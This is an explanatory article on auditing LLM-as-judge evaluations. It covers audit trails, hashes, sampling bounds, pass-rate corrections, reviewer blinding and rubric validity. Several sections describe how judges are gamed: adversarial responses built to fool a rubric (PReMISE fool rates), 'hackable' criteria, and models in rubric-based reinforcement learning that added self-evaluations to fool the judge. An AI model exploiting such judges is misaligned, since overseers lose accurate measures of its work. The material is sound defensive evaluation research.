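Storage is the easiest part of keeping the record. In JudgeArena's example, the table of individual results for 30 comparisons is 155 kilobytes, so a million comparisons would need about 5 gigabytes. Long documents and reasoning traces need more, but text is cheap to store. It takes more work to keep the files organised so that someone can still match a verdict to the right prompt and rubric three years later.

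Privacy is a harder problem because the most useful fields are often the most sensitive. The prompt containing the tenant's question about her deposit might also include her name, her address and details of a dispute with her landlord. The developer can protect her by removing names before grading, provided the judge doesn't need them. If the developer removes them only from the stored copy, the record no longer matches the prompt the judge was given, and a rerun might give a different verdict for that reason alone. Deleting the files on a set date limits the harm from a leak, but nobody can check the verdict after that date.

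Another problem with publishing everything is that AI developers can train on the test questions, accidentally or on purpose, as seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified. They can also use the rubric and judge prompt to train a system to score well with that particular judge.

Evaluators can keep the test secret. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Scale AI also held back the data for a new chemistry test, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. Secrecy protects the test but also prevents outsiders from finding faults like the ones OpenAI found.

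#### Restricted access for auditors

A compromise is to give the full record only to an auditor who agrees to keep it confidential. She can read the prompts, check the evidence and rerun some of the verdicts, then publish her findings without the test questions or personal details. She should pick the sample herself, because a developer who picks it can leave out embarrassing cases. She also needs access to the failed and repeated calls.

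Everyone else still has to trust the auditor. If the developer pays her and can replace her, that trust may be misplaced, so a second auditor with access to the same files would be a useful safeguard.

#### Published hashes

A developer can also publish a hash of a file while keeping the file private. RULERS uses a hash to lock its rubric, and the same technique works for a set of test questions or a full audit trail. If an auditor later receives the file, she can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. If the hashes match, the two files are almost certainly identical.

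If the developer publishes the rubric's hash before grading starts, she can't change the rubric unnoticed after seeing which system won. Zhang and Yang did something similar for a whole study. They froze their prompts, code and analysis in six stages, each before any judge had produced results for that stage. A hash published after grading shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published.

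A hash does not hide a short text such as "fail" or a patient's name, because someone can guess the text and check the guess by computing its hash. Adding a long random string to the file before computing the hash prevents this, as long as the string stays secret.

The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that a developer could grade her system ten times and publish a valid hash of only the highest-scoring run. Including the previous record's hash in each new record would expose a deletion from the middle of the log, because the hash stored in the next record would no longer match the record before it. But it wouldn't reveal a run that she never logged. An independent organisation could prevent this by running the judge and keeping the log itself, though it would need access to the private prompts.

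## Which verdicts people should check, and what the checks prove

An audit trail lets an outsider trace a verdict back to its evidence, but someone still has to read the output to check whether the verdict is right. Reading every output would remove the reason to use a model judge, so people have to read only a sample, and how they choose it limits what they can conclude.

### Random and targeted samples

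Suppose a judge has graded 2,000 incident summaries and the operations manager has time to check 200 verdicts. She could choose them at random to estimate how often the judge is wrong. Or she could choose verdicts that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if they were. These might include cases where two judges disagreed, the judge couldn't assess a criterion, the rubric leaves a conflict unresolved, or the incident was serious.

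Suppose a program flags 200 verdicts for these reasons, and the judge is wrong on 80 of them and on 135 of the other 1,800. The manager finds 80 mistakes by checking the flagged verdicts, while a random sample of the same size would contain 21 or 22 on average, so the targeted sample is far better for repairing bad verdicts.

The judge is wrong on 40% of the flagged verdicts but on about 11% of all verdicts (215 of 2,000), because the program flagged the ones that looked doubtful. A targeted sample can also make a judge look more accurate than it is, for instance if the most serious incidents happen to have the clearest reports. It can miss most of the mistakes too, as in this example, where 135 of the 215 are among the verdicts that the program didn't flag.

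The manager can serve both purposes by drawing a random sample from each group and weighting each group's error rate by its share of all verdicts. If she checked 100 verdicts from each, she would expect error rates of about 40% among flagged verdicts and 7.5% among the rest. Flagged verdicts are a tenth of the total, so her estimate of the overall error rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 7.5%, or 10.75%. If she pooled the 200 checks without weighting them, she would get about 24%.

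*SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models respect the norms of research integrity, used groups in this way. Its 21,600 responses came from prompts in five framings, and three people independently graded 200 responses from each framing. Agreement was lowest on the "covert" prompts, both among the people and between the people and the AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The two judges gave the same decision on 96.3% of the 20,548 responses they both graded. Someone who checked only their disagreements would have read about 760 responses and missed every mistake the judges shared, along with the 1,052 responses that lacked a valid verdict from at least one judge.

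For the random part, a program should draw the sample from the full log, including failed calls, and the reviewer shouldn't swap out cases that prove tedious. She will learn less from sixty summaries of the same six reports than from summaries of sixty different reports, because a judge that misreads one report will probably misgrade all ten summaries of it.

### No mistakes in 60 checks

If the manager checks 60 random verdicts and finds no mistakes, the judge could still be wrong fairly often. With a true error rate of $e$, the probability of 60 correct verdicts in a row is $(1-e)^{60}$. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, she sets this to 5%:

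$$(1-e)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

So at 95% confidence she can rule out error rates above about 5%, but not a rate of 4%. When the checks find no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

| Random checks, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The number of verdicts she sampled from hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Sixty checks give her about as precise an estimate for 2,000 verdicts as for two million. If she finds three mistakes in the 60, her best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but by the same method the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

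The bound is weaker still for a single kind of verdict. If the judge passes 80% of summaries, a sample of 60 contains only about 12 that it failed. Even if all 12 verdicts are correct, up to 22% of the judge's failing verdicts could be wrong. That bound matters more than the overall one to a writer whose good summaries keep getting rejected.

### Correcting the pass rate

The manager needs two figures to tell whether a judge's mistakes push the overall pass rate up or down, because an error rate doesn't show the direction. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs (those a human reviewer would pass) that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it fails.

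With both figures, she can correct the observed pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the short derivation. Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The judge's passes consist of the good outputs it recognises and the bad ones it lets through, so the observed pass rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

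Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The true pass rate is then (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. For 1,000 outputs, the counts are:

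| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 731 | 38 | 769 |
| Bad outputs | 69 | 162 | 231 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The judge makes 107 mistakes, but its pass rate is only 3 points too high because the 38 good outputs it failed offset more than half of the 69 bad ones it passed. The correction fixes only the overall pass rate and doesn't identify which 69 of the 800 passes are wrong.

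The same judge can be much further off for another system. If 40% of a system's outputs are good, this judge will pass 56% of all its outputs. If more than about 86% are good, the judge will report too low a pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that any imperfect judge that does better than chance compresses scores this way. This judge shrinks every difference between systems to 65% of its true size, so a real lead of 10 points shows up as 6.5.

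The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the formula then divides by zero. Such a judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about which are good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable well before that point. The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a corrected rate of −8% if the judge above passed only 25% of a system's outputs. The cause might be chance in a small sample, or the specificity might be wrong for this system.

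### The cost of estimating the error rates

The manager doesn't know the sensitivity and specificity exactly. She estimates them from outputs that people have also graded, and any error in the estimates carries over into the corrected rate. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use has a term for each source of error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

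Here $n$ is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the human-graded set. More judge verdicts shrink only the first term. The denominator makes every term grow as the judge gets closer to chance.

Suppose the 80% comes from 2,000 summaries, and the manager draws another 200 at random from the same source for people to grade. About 154 will be good and 46 bad. The 95% margin on the corrected rate is 6.8 percentage points, so the true pass rate could be from 70% to 84%. If she ignored the judge's mistakes, she would report 80% with a margin of 1.8 points, a range that excludes the true 77%.

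If she used only the 200 human grades and none of the 2,000 judge verdicts, she would estimate the pass rate at 77% with a margin of 5.8 points, which is narrower than the corrected judge's margin. The formula uses the human grades only to measure the judge's accuracy, even though they also estimate the pass rate directly.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method Angelopoulos and colleagues developed in 2023, avoids this waste. It starts with the judge's pass rate on the large set and adds the average difference between people's verdicts and the judge's (people minus judge) on the small one. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the large set and 82% of the small set, while people pass 79% of the small set. The judge's pass rate is 3 points too high on the outputs that both graded, so the estimate is 80 − 3 = 77%. People's rate of 79% was a little high because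 the small set happened to contain easier summaries.

A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p} - \hat{p}_{\text{small}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the human pass rate on the small set, $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{p}_{\text{small}}$ are the judge's pass rates on the two sets, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to minimise the variance. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the original method, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge. The standard formulas give these margins for the manager's 2,000 and 200 summaries:

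| Method | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ±6.8 |
| 200 human grades alone | ±5.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±4.9 |
| PPI++, best λ | ±4.4 |

She would need about 350 human grades to reach 4.4 points without the judge, so the judge saves her about 150. That is useful, but it falls far short of replacing human grading. Even with unlimited verdicts from this judge, her 200 human grades would be equivalent to only about 375 human grades alone. A more accurate judge would save her more grading.

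#### Reusing human grades

The older correction is better suited to comparing many systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that prediction-powered inference needs human grades for each system under test, while sensitivity and specificity can carry over from one system to the next. A developer comparing ten systems could then use one set of 200 human grades instead of ten sets. Lee and colleagues add that their correction still works if the human-graded set has a different share of good outputs, so she can deliberately include more bad ones to estimate the specificity more precisely. Filling the set with unusually hard cases would skew the correction, though, because the judge's error rates on those won't match its error rates on ordinary outputs.

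All this assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every system. That is doubtful when a new system is much better than the old one, since its remaining faults may be subtler. If the judge's specificity fell from 0.70 to 0.50 on the new system, an observed rate of 80% would mean a true rate of 67%, but correcting with the old figures would still give 77%. A few dozen human grades of bad outputs from the new system would probably reveal a drop that large.

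Lee and colleagues also describe a case in which about 200 human grades give an interval less than 10 points wide. This case is favourable because the judge passes 30% of outputs with a specificity of 0.7, so the corrected pass rate is exactly 0 and the part of the interval below zero is cut off.

### Reading an agreement figure

Many evaluations report only how often the judge agreed with people, not its sensitivity or specificity. Norman and colleagues measured how misleading that can be, using 21 judges, three sets of labelled comparisons and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points, depending on the judge. The gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench, whose labels mark objectively correct answers, and about 10 on RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

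Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it on MT-Bench. They take chance agreement to be about one third, since the verdict can be A, B or a tie. At that rate, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report 0.48. Their raw figure probably leaves out pairs that people called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement for GPT-4 with ties included, which gives a kappa of 0.49 by the same calculation, so ties probably account for a large part of the gap. The advice to report kappa still holds, but kappa and raw agreement should cover the same outputs.

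Their results are also a warning against borrowing someone else's check:

| Judge | MT-Bench: raw, kappa | JudgeBench: raw, kappa | RewardBench: raw, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85%, 0.51 | 96%, 0.84 | 96%, 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84%, 0.47 | 66%, 0.28 | 89%, 0.77 |

The two judges look almost interchangeable on MT-Bench, where Llama ranked 5th of 21, but Llama fell to 20th on JudgeBench. Most of the models that can reason ran with their reasoning turned off or kept short, so they might do better in normal use. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels. For a developer with a specific task, a random sample of her own outputs is a more relevant test.

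### When two answers are reasonable

Each of these calculations treats the human grade as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people don't disagree, or that a fixed procedure has settled their disagreements. That assumption is fine for the number of affected customers, but when the question is whether a remark is toxic, a careful reader may find both "yes" and "no" defensible.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and argue that it can lead developers to choose the wrong judge. The problem arises when the rating form allows only one answer. Suppose 100 people read the comment "Nice work, genius" and have to say whether it is toxic. Thirty think only "no" is reasonable. The other seventy think either answer is reasonable but, when forced to choose, give the writer the benefit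 of the doubt, so all 100 answer "no".

Suppose Judge A also finds both answers reasonable but, when it can give only one, says "yes" to be cautious. Judge B sees only an innocent compliment and says "no". Everyone else's forced answer is also "no", so the usual check selects B.

If people and judges can instead mark every answer they find reasonable, the result flips:

| | Marks "yes" as reasonable | Marks "no" as reasonable | Squared distance from people |
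|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.7 | 1.0 | |
| Judge A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Judge B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.49 |

Judge A is much closer to how people read the comment. If the developer wants a filter that removes anything at least half of readers could reasonably call toxic, using A would remove the comment and using B would keep it. The forced answers can't show which judge is closer, because 100 people who all found the comment harmless would have given the same 100 "no" answers.

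Guerdan and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing a judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models as judges. They scored each chosen judge on how well it then filtered outputs or estimated how many had a given property. Judges chosen on forced answers did up to 31% worse than those chosen on sets of reasonable answers.

A preprint of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), covers eight of the models. The judges handled borderline cases very differently. When a judge picked the negative answer about a summary's fluency, the chance that it also found the positive one reasonable ranged from 10% to 53%. On that task, one common measure of agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing the judge by that measure increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points. On another task,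 using the forced answers still led to the best judge.

The main weakness is that nobody asked the human raters which answers they found reasonable. The existing datasets contained only forced answers, so the researchers modelled the missing responses by assuming that people who chose the negative answer would also accept the positive one at a fixed rate. They tried a range of rates taken from the judges' own behaviour. The 31% is therefore the largest loss under plausible assumptions, and the loss with real raters could be smaller. Another weakness is that the AI judges are old models.

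The remedies take little enough effort to try regardless. The best is to remove the ambiguity by adding a "maybe" option and stating exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, reviewers can mark every reasonable answer. If a developer already has thousands of forced answers, she can have reviewers also mark every reasonable answer for a small subset, then use that subset to interpret the rest. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete data. Being able to mark both answers lets a hurried reviewer avoid deciding, so anyone who does should add a sentence on how each answer could be right.

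### Reviewing blind

A reviewer who sees "Fail: the summary omits the next action" before she reads the summary will look for the omission. She may find a real fault faster, but she may also accept a doubtful one, or stop before she notices something the judge missed.

Even a modest tendency to agree with the judge distorts the results. In the example with 107 mistakes in 1,000, suppose reviewers who can see the verdict accept half of those mistakes. Measured agreement would rise from 89% to 95%, and measured specificity from 0.70 to 0.84, although the judge had not changed. Every rate corrected with those figures would then be wrong too.

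A 2023 experiment by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gives good reason to expect such a pull. Radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when an AI system had suggested the wrong category, and even the very experienced ones were affected. Grading text is a different task, though, so the effect may differ in size.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested whether the way a model is described also influences people's impressions of it. Each of 162 participants worked with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks, after seeing a page that presented it as itself, a better model or a worse one. Before they started, those who expected a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a worse one at 4.79. Using the model narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The description had no effect on the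 quality of what participants produced. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted how their impressions changed, but the quality of their work didn't.

This is a good reason to hide the model's name from reviewers. It is weaker evidence about judges' verdicts, because Morabito and colleagues didn't show participants any. The participants also gave general impressions of a model, which expectations can influence more than they can influence answers to a question such as "Does the summary give the number of customers?"

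A developer can measure how much seeing the judge's verdict influences her reviewers by hiding it for a random half of the sample. If reviewers agree with the judge on 85% of the outputs where the verdict is hidden and 95% of those where it is shown, seeing it is probably swaying them. With 100 outputs in each half, though, a gap of a few points could be chance.

When reviewers check a random sample to estimate the judge's error rate, they should see only the output, its sources and the rubric, and store their grade before they see the judge's. Afterwards they can read the judge's rationale, which may point to a fault they overlooked, and record any change as a second grade. Blinding matters less for targeted checks, because they aren't used to estimate an error rate. If the aim is to correct 200 doubtful verdicts quickly, showing reviewers the judge's quotations saves time.

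### Second reviewers and adjudication

One blind reviewer can still be idiosyncratic, so a second person has to grade at least part of the sample without seeing the first person's grades. The choice of second person matters, because close agreement between one pair can make the human standard look more settled than it is. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had people grade 50 answers from medical AI systems for whether they showed appropriate uncertainty. The paper's author and one clinician agreed on 47 of the 50, with a kappa of 0.88, but kappa between that clinician and a second, independent one was only 0.47.

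The paper attributes part of the low kappa to most answers falling into one category. But a statistic less sensitive to that imbalance was only 0.50, so most of the disagreement seems real. The disagreement also affects how the judges are assessed. All four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and combining them didn't bring them closer to the clinicians. These results are uncertain with 50 items, but a developer should calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity against each clinician separately. If the corrected pass rate is 77% by one clinician's standard and 60% by the other's, an average would hide that difference.

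Sometimes people agree too little for their grades to support a correction. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three annotators scored legal reasoning from 1 to 5. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.09 and 0.14. The paper still calls their agreement strong, partly because all three ranked the three experimental settings in the same order. That ranking may well be sound, but an individual score from one of these annotators is a poor test of a model judge. The three model judges agreed much more, at 0.41, but the paper concludes that they share a pattern of their own and shouldn't replace the annotators.

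Adjudication settles the remaining disagreements. Two reviewers grade separately, and then a third person, or the two together, decides the cases on which they differ. In *SciIntBench*, the three annotators were unanimous on 88.3% of the 1,000 responses, which left 117 to resolve. Some disagreements are slips, such as overlooking a sentence, which the adjudicator can correct. Others come from unclear wording in the rubric, which then needs a new version. If both reviewers understood the rubric and still differ, the label should be that both grades are reasonable. The original grades should always stay in the record, because the adjudicated labels alone would suggest that everyone had agreed.

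The choice of cases to adjudicate can also bias the result. Rechecking only the verdicts on which the reviewer and the judge differ can raise the judge's measured accuracy but never lower it. Suppose they agree on 54 of 60 verdicts, and on a second look the reviewer accepts the judge's verdict on 3 of the other 6. The judge's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but any mistakes they share in the 54 agreements still count as correct because nobody rechecks them. To keep the estimate fair, the adjudicator should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which cases were agreements or which grade came from the judge.

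## Testing whether a rubric measures what it names

People and a model judge can apply a rubric in the same way and all reward the wrong thing. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that takes back electronics within 30 days and a chatbot that fluently invents a 60-day limit. Suppose the shop's rubric requires that an answer state a time limit in days, stay polite and use at most 60 words. Any careful grader would agree that the invented answer meets all three criteria. Checking the judge against people who use the same rubric can't expose this fault, because the fault is in the rubric.

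### Defects that look like precision

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine defects derived from experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics. Five are vague wording, facts to check with no source provided, several requirements bundled into one criterion, missing requirements and badly chosen weights. The other four are easier to overlook because criteria that have them can still be clearly worded.

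To measure the damage, the researchers took 60 rubrics written by experts, half from GDPval and half from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A language model inserted one kind of defect into half of a rubric's criteria. Five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.5, then voted on whether each criterion was essential to the task. If $n$ of the $N$ experts say yes, the criterion's content validity ratio is

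$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

It runs from −1, when nobody considers the criterion essential, to 1, when everybody does.

| Defect | Example | Change in average CVR: GDPval, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | An essay rubric rewards "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "writing is easy to understand" separately | No clear change |
| Rigid | A rubric for code that reads a data file demands one particular library | −0.87, −0.42 |
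| Misaligned | A rubric for a haiku about winter requires five academic citations | −0.65, −0.45 |
| Hackable | A rubric for a recommendation rewards ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not | −0.80, −0.61 |

A criterion is "hackable" if an output can earn its points through a surface feature, such as a keyword, a heading or length. For this defect, the average fall of 0.7 equals about 3.5 of the five votes on each rewritten criterion. Voting did not detect redundancy, because a copy of an essential criterion also looks essential, but a separate measure of similarity between criteria did.

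These figures describe only the rubrics. Aich and colleagues didn't have a judge grade outputs with the damaged versions, so we don't know how many verdicts each defect would change. The closest they come is to calculate how much of the score an output keeps if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. In the worst case for each original rubric, the output kept 95% on average. Much of that is due to the rubrics' length. They had about 15 criteria each, and if 15 criteria are weighted equally, an output that fails one still keeps 93%.

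They also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the criteria that GPT-5.5 judged less essential. The human expert who set the weights may have been a better judge of what was essential than GPT-5.5.

A model can help look for defects, but it raises many false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 named the inserted defect, or correctly found none, in 56.7% of cases, but recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier based on the researchers' measures identified 75% of the defects, but it could compare each damaged rubric with the original. Claude couldn't, and neither can a developer who has only one version.

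### Changing only what should count

Another approach is to edit an output and see whether the verdict responds. The label-swap tests described earlier do half of this, since they change something irrelevant and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that passed every output without reading it would do perfectly on them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, add the other half, which is to change only the quality named in the criterion and check that the verdict changes too. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who surveyed rubrics.)

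Whether an edit is relevant depends on the criterion. Here are three edits to a correct 70-word summary of the invented incident report:

| Edit | "Adds no claim absent from the report" | "Has at most 80 words" |
|---|---|---|
| Change "1,240 customers" to "2,140 customers" | Verdict should change | Verdict should stay |
| Change "stopped" to "halted" | Verdict should stay | Verdict should stay |
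| Repeat supported facts until it has 95 words | Verdict should stay | Verdict should change |

Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims to test whether judges notice when a claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example from "some" cases to "all". Others made it more forceful, such as by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". Harmless edits changed the formatting, tone or order of clauses.

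Three annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. They rejected edits that didn't work as intended, which left 246 relevant and 96 harmless ones. The researchers had also planned harmless edits that lengthened the text, but dropped them because the annotators couldn't agree that the meaning stayed the same. The results therefore don't show how the judges respond to length.

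For each judge, the researchers calculated two figures:

$$S = P(\text{verdict stays} \mid \text{harmless edit})$$

$$R = P(\text{verdict changes} \mid \text{relevant edit})$$

The researchers called $S$ invariance and $R$ sensitivity. The seven judges were mostly small or inexpensive models. Each gave a graded score, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance at 90% or higher. Invariance averaged 94.5%, but sensitivity averaged only 31.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 9.3%. The judges caught 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that made it more forceful. Deleting a cautious word such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

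Part of the low sensitivity comes from the cut-off. A looser one would catch more relevant edits but also react to more harmless ones. A judge that uses only a few points on the scale may also detect a small change and still give the same score. The test included none of the strongest models of late 2026. Even so, checking only whether a verdict stays the same would have made all seven judges look good.

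#### Do reliability and validity limit each other?

Chen and colleagues prove that neither figure limits the other. For any $s$ and $r$ between 0 and 1, they construct a judge that keeps its verdict after a harmless edit with probability $s$ and changes it after a relevant edit with probability $r$. This is possible because no edit is both harmless and relevant. A judge that always answers "pass" has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Averaging the two figures would give both of these useless judges 0.5, so an evaluator should report them separately.

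The proof shows that even perfect invariance doesn't indicate whether a judge notices relevant changes. But Chen and colleagues' conclusion that reliability and validity place no bound on each other is too broad. They define a valid judge as one that passes both halves of the test, so a judge whose verdict changes after harmless edits can't be valid. This fits the traditional view, which Aich and colleagues also hold, that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. The proof also concerns judges that could exist, and the two figures may well be related in real judges.

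The paper's abstract also claims that telling a model to be accurate affects the two kinds of overstatement in opposite ways. The section on that experiment lists the effects as "not measured", so the claim is only a prediction.

#### Scoring well without reading for quality

Chen and colleagues think that judges do well on public tests, despite missing so many relevant changes, partly because of the tests themselves. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, so the predictors could not assess the quality in question. The predictors still picked the answer that the dataset labelled as better in 54.7% of pairs on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both versions of RewardBench and 67.4% on MT-Bench.

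The paper describes this as reproducing 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, but the range covers only four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers instead of pairs. Guessing would match 50%, so the predictors beat chance by 5 to 17 percentage points. A formatting rule could match 65% of MT-Bench's votes, so matching that many doesn't show that a judge uses anything more than formatting, whereas matching 85% would.

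The labels on MT-Bench are people's votes, and people may prefer longer answers because those answers tend to be more thorough. A predictor based on length would then match a real preference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this explanation from a flaw in the dataset. A developer can run the same check on her own labels by scoring a rule such as "pick the longer answer" against them and reporting the result beside the judge's.

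### PReMISE: auditing a rubric and its judge together

The same model can be a good judge with one rubric and a poor one with another. Roy and colleagues therefore treat each combination of model and rubric as a separate judge. They study reusable rubrics, which apply to many prompts, and audit four properties:

| Property | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Structure | Three models check whether each criterion covers one behaviour, is consistent, has a clear scope, and gives conditions that a judge can observe and apply |
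| Reliability | Agreement between judge models, and stability when they rerun a judge or paraphrase the rubric |
| Preference fit | How often the judge picks the response that people preferred, and whether the criteria apply to the prompts and cover different qualities |
| Resistance to attack | How often a response gets a high score while violating the purpose of a criterion |

To test the last property, an attacking model reads a criterion and writes a response that should score well without having the intended quality. The judge scores it from 0 to 10. If the score is at least 7, another model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the response is an exploit. The fool rate is the share of all attacks that score at least 7 and that this model confirms as exploits.

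Roy and colleagues compared their rubrics with those from five earlier methods, including AgentEval, Inverse CAI and Auto-Rubric. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between judges.

| Rubric | Agreement between judges | Fool rate | Match with human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
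| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, after preference repair | 0.50 | 43% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, after attack repair | 0.52 | 36% | 64.9% |

No rubric was best on every property. AgentEval and Inverse CAI had almost the same agreement, but attacks on Inverse CAI succeeded much more often. Auto-Rubric was the most resistant to attacks, but on one dataset its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average.

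The preference repair removes a criterion if the response people preferred doesn't score higher on it often enough. For example, a criterion about length may give the two responses different scores in many pairs, but score the preferred one higher only half the time. The repair raised agreement with human preferences by 3.6 percentage points, which brought the rubric level with the other methods but not clearly ahead. With the smaller judge Qwen3 32B, the repaired rubric did worse than no rubric.

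The attack repair uses a model to rewrite criteria. The model reads examples of the judge's mistakes and proposes changes, such as capping the score for outputs with a certain fault or listing things that shouldn't earn credit. For the shop, a new clause might cap an answer at 3 points if the time limit it gives contradicts the returns policy. Roy and colleagues kept a change only if it lowered the fool rate without an unacceptable loss of reliability. When they allowed a larger loss, the fool rate fell further, to 30%, and agreement fell to 0.49.

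These two repairs fixed different faults. The attack repair left the match with human preferences unchanged, and the preference repair lowered the fool rate by only 3 points. The fool rates are uncertain. When three people reviewed a sample of the confirmed exploits, a majority accepted 72.7% of them as valid. If that share held for all the confirmed exploits, the attack repair would have lowered the rate from about 34% to 26%. A stronger attacker might also find exploits that this one missed.

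### When a model trains on the rubric

Rubric defects matter more when developers use the scores to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs, the judge scores them, and training makes outputs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a criterion rewards keywords, the model can learn to add them without trying to cheat. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions an earlier case in which models added long evaluations of their own work, which fooled the judge.

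#### Replacing saturated criteria

A sound criterion can also stop being useful as the model improves. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, trained Qwen3 4B, a small model, to write video scripts. It wrote eight scripts for each request, and Qwen3.7-Plus scored them on a rubric. Training then used each script's advantage over the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the total score of script $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight totals, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A criterion on which all eight scripts get full marks adds the same amount to every total and to the mean, so it cancels out. Tian and colleagues call such a criterion saturated.

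RARE replaces up to three saturated criteria at a time. GPT-5.4 compares the eight scripts and writes new criteria for differences that the remaining criteria don't capture. The judge scores the same scripts on the new criteria before training continues. Criteria that every script scores badly on stay in the rubric, since the model may still need to learn to meet them.

In one case, all eight scripts included every element the user had requested. The replacement criterion was whether events had a coherent cause. One script got no points for it because it explained a ghost as a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

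The researchers measured progress on 596 new requests with twelve criteria that RARE never changed. The untrained model averaged 63.7 out of 100, and training with a fixed rubric for each request raised this to 72.0. RARE reached 75.8 when its new criteria targeted flaws, but only 74.0 when they described desirable qualities. Training with fixed rubrics therefore produced most of the improvement. Of the 846 new criteria that the researchers followed into the second round of training, 24.5% were already saturated again.

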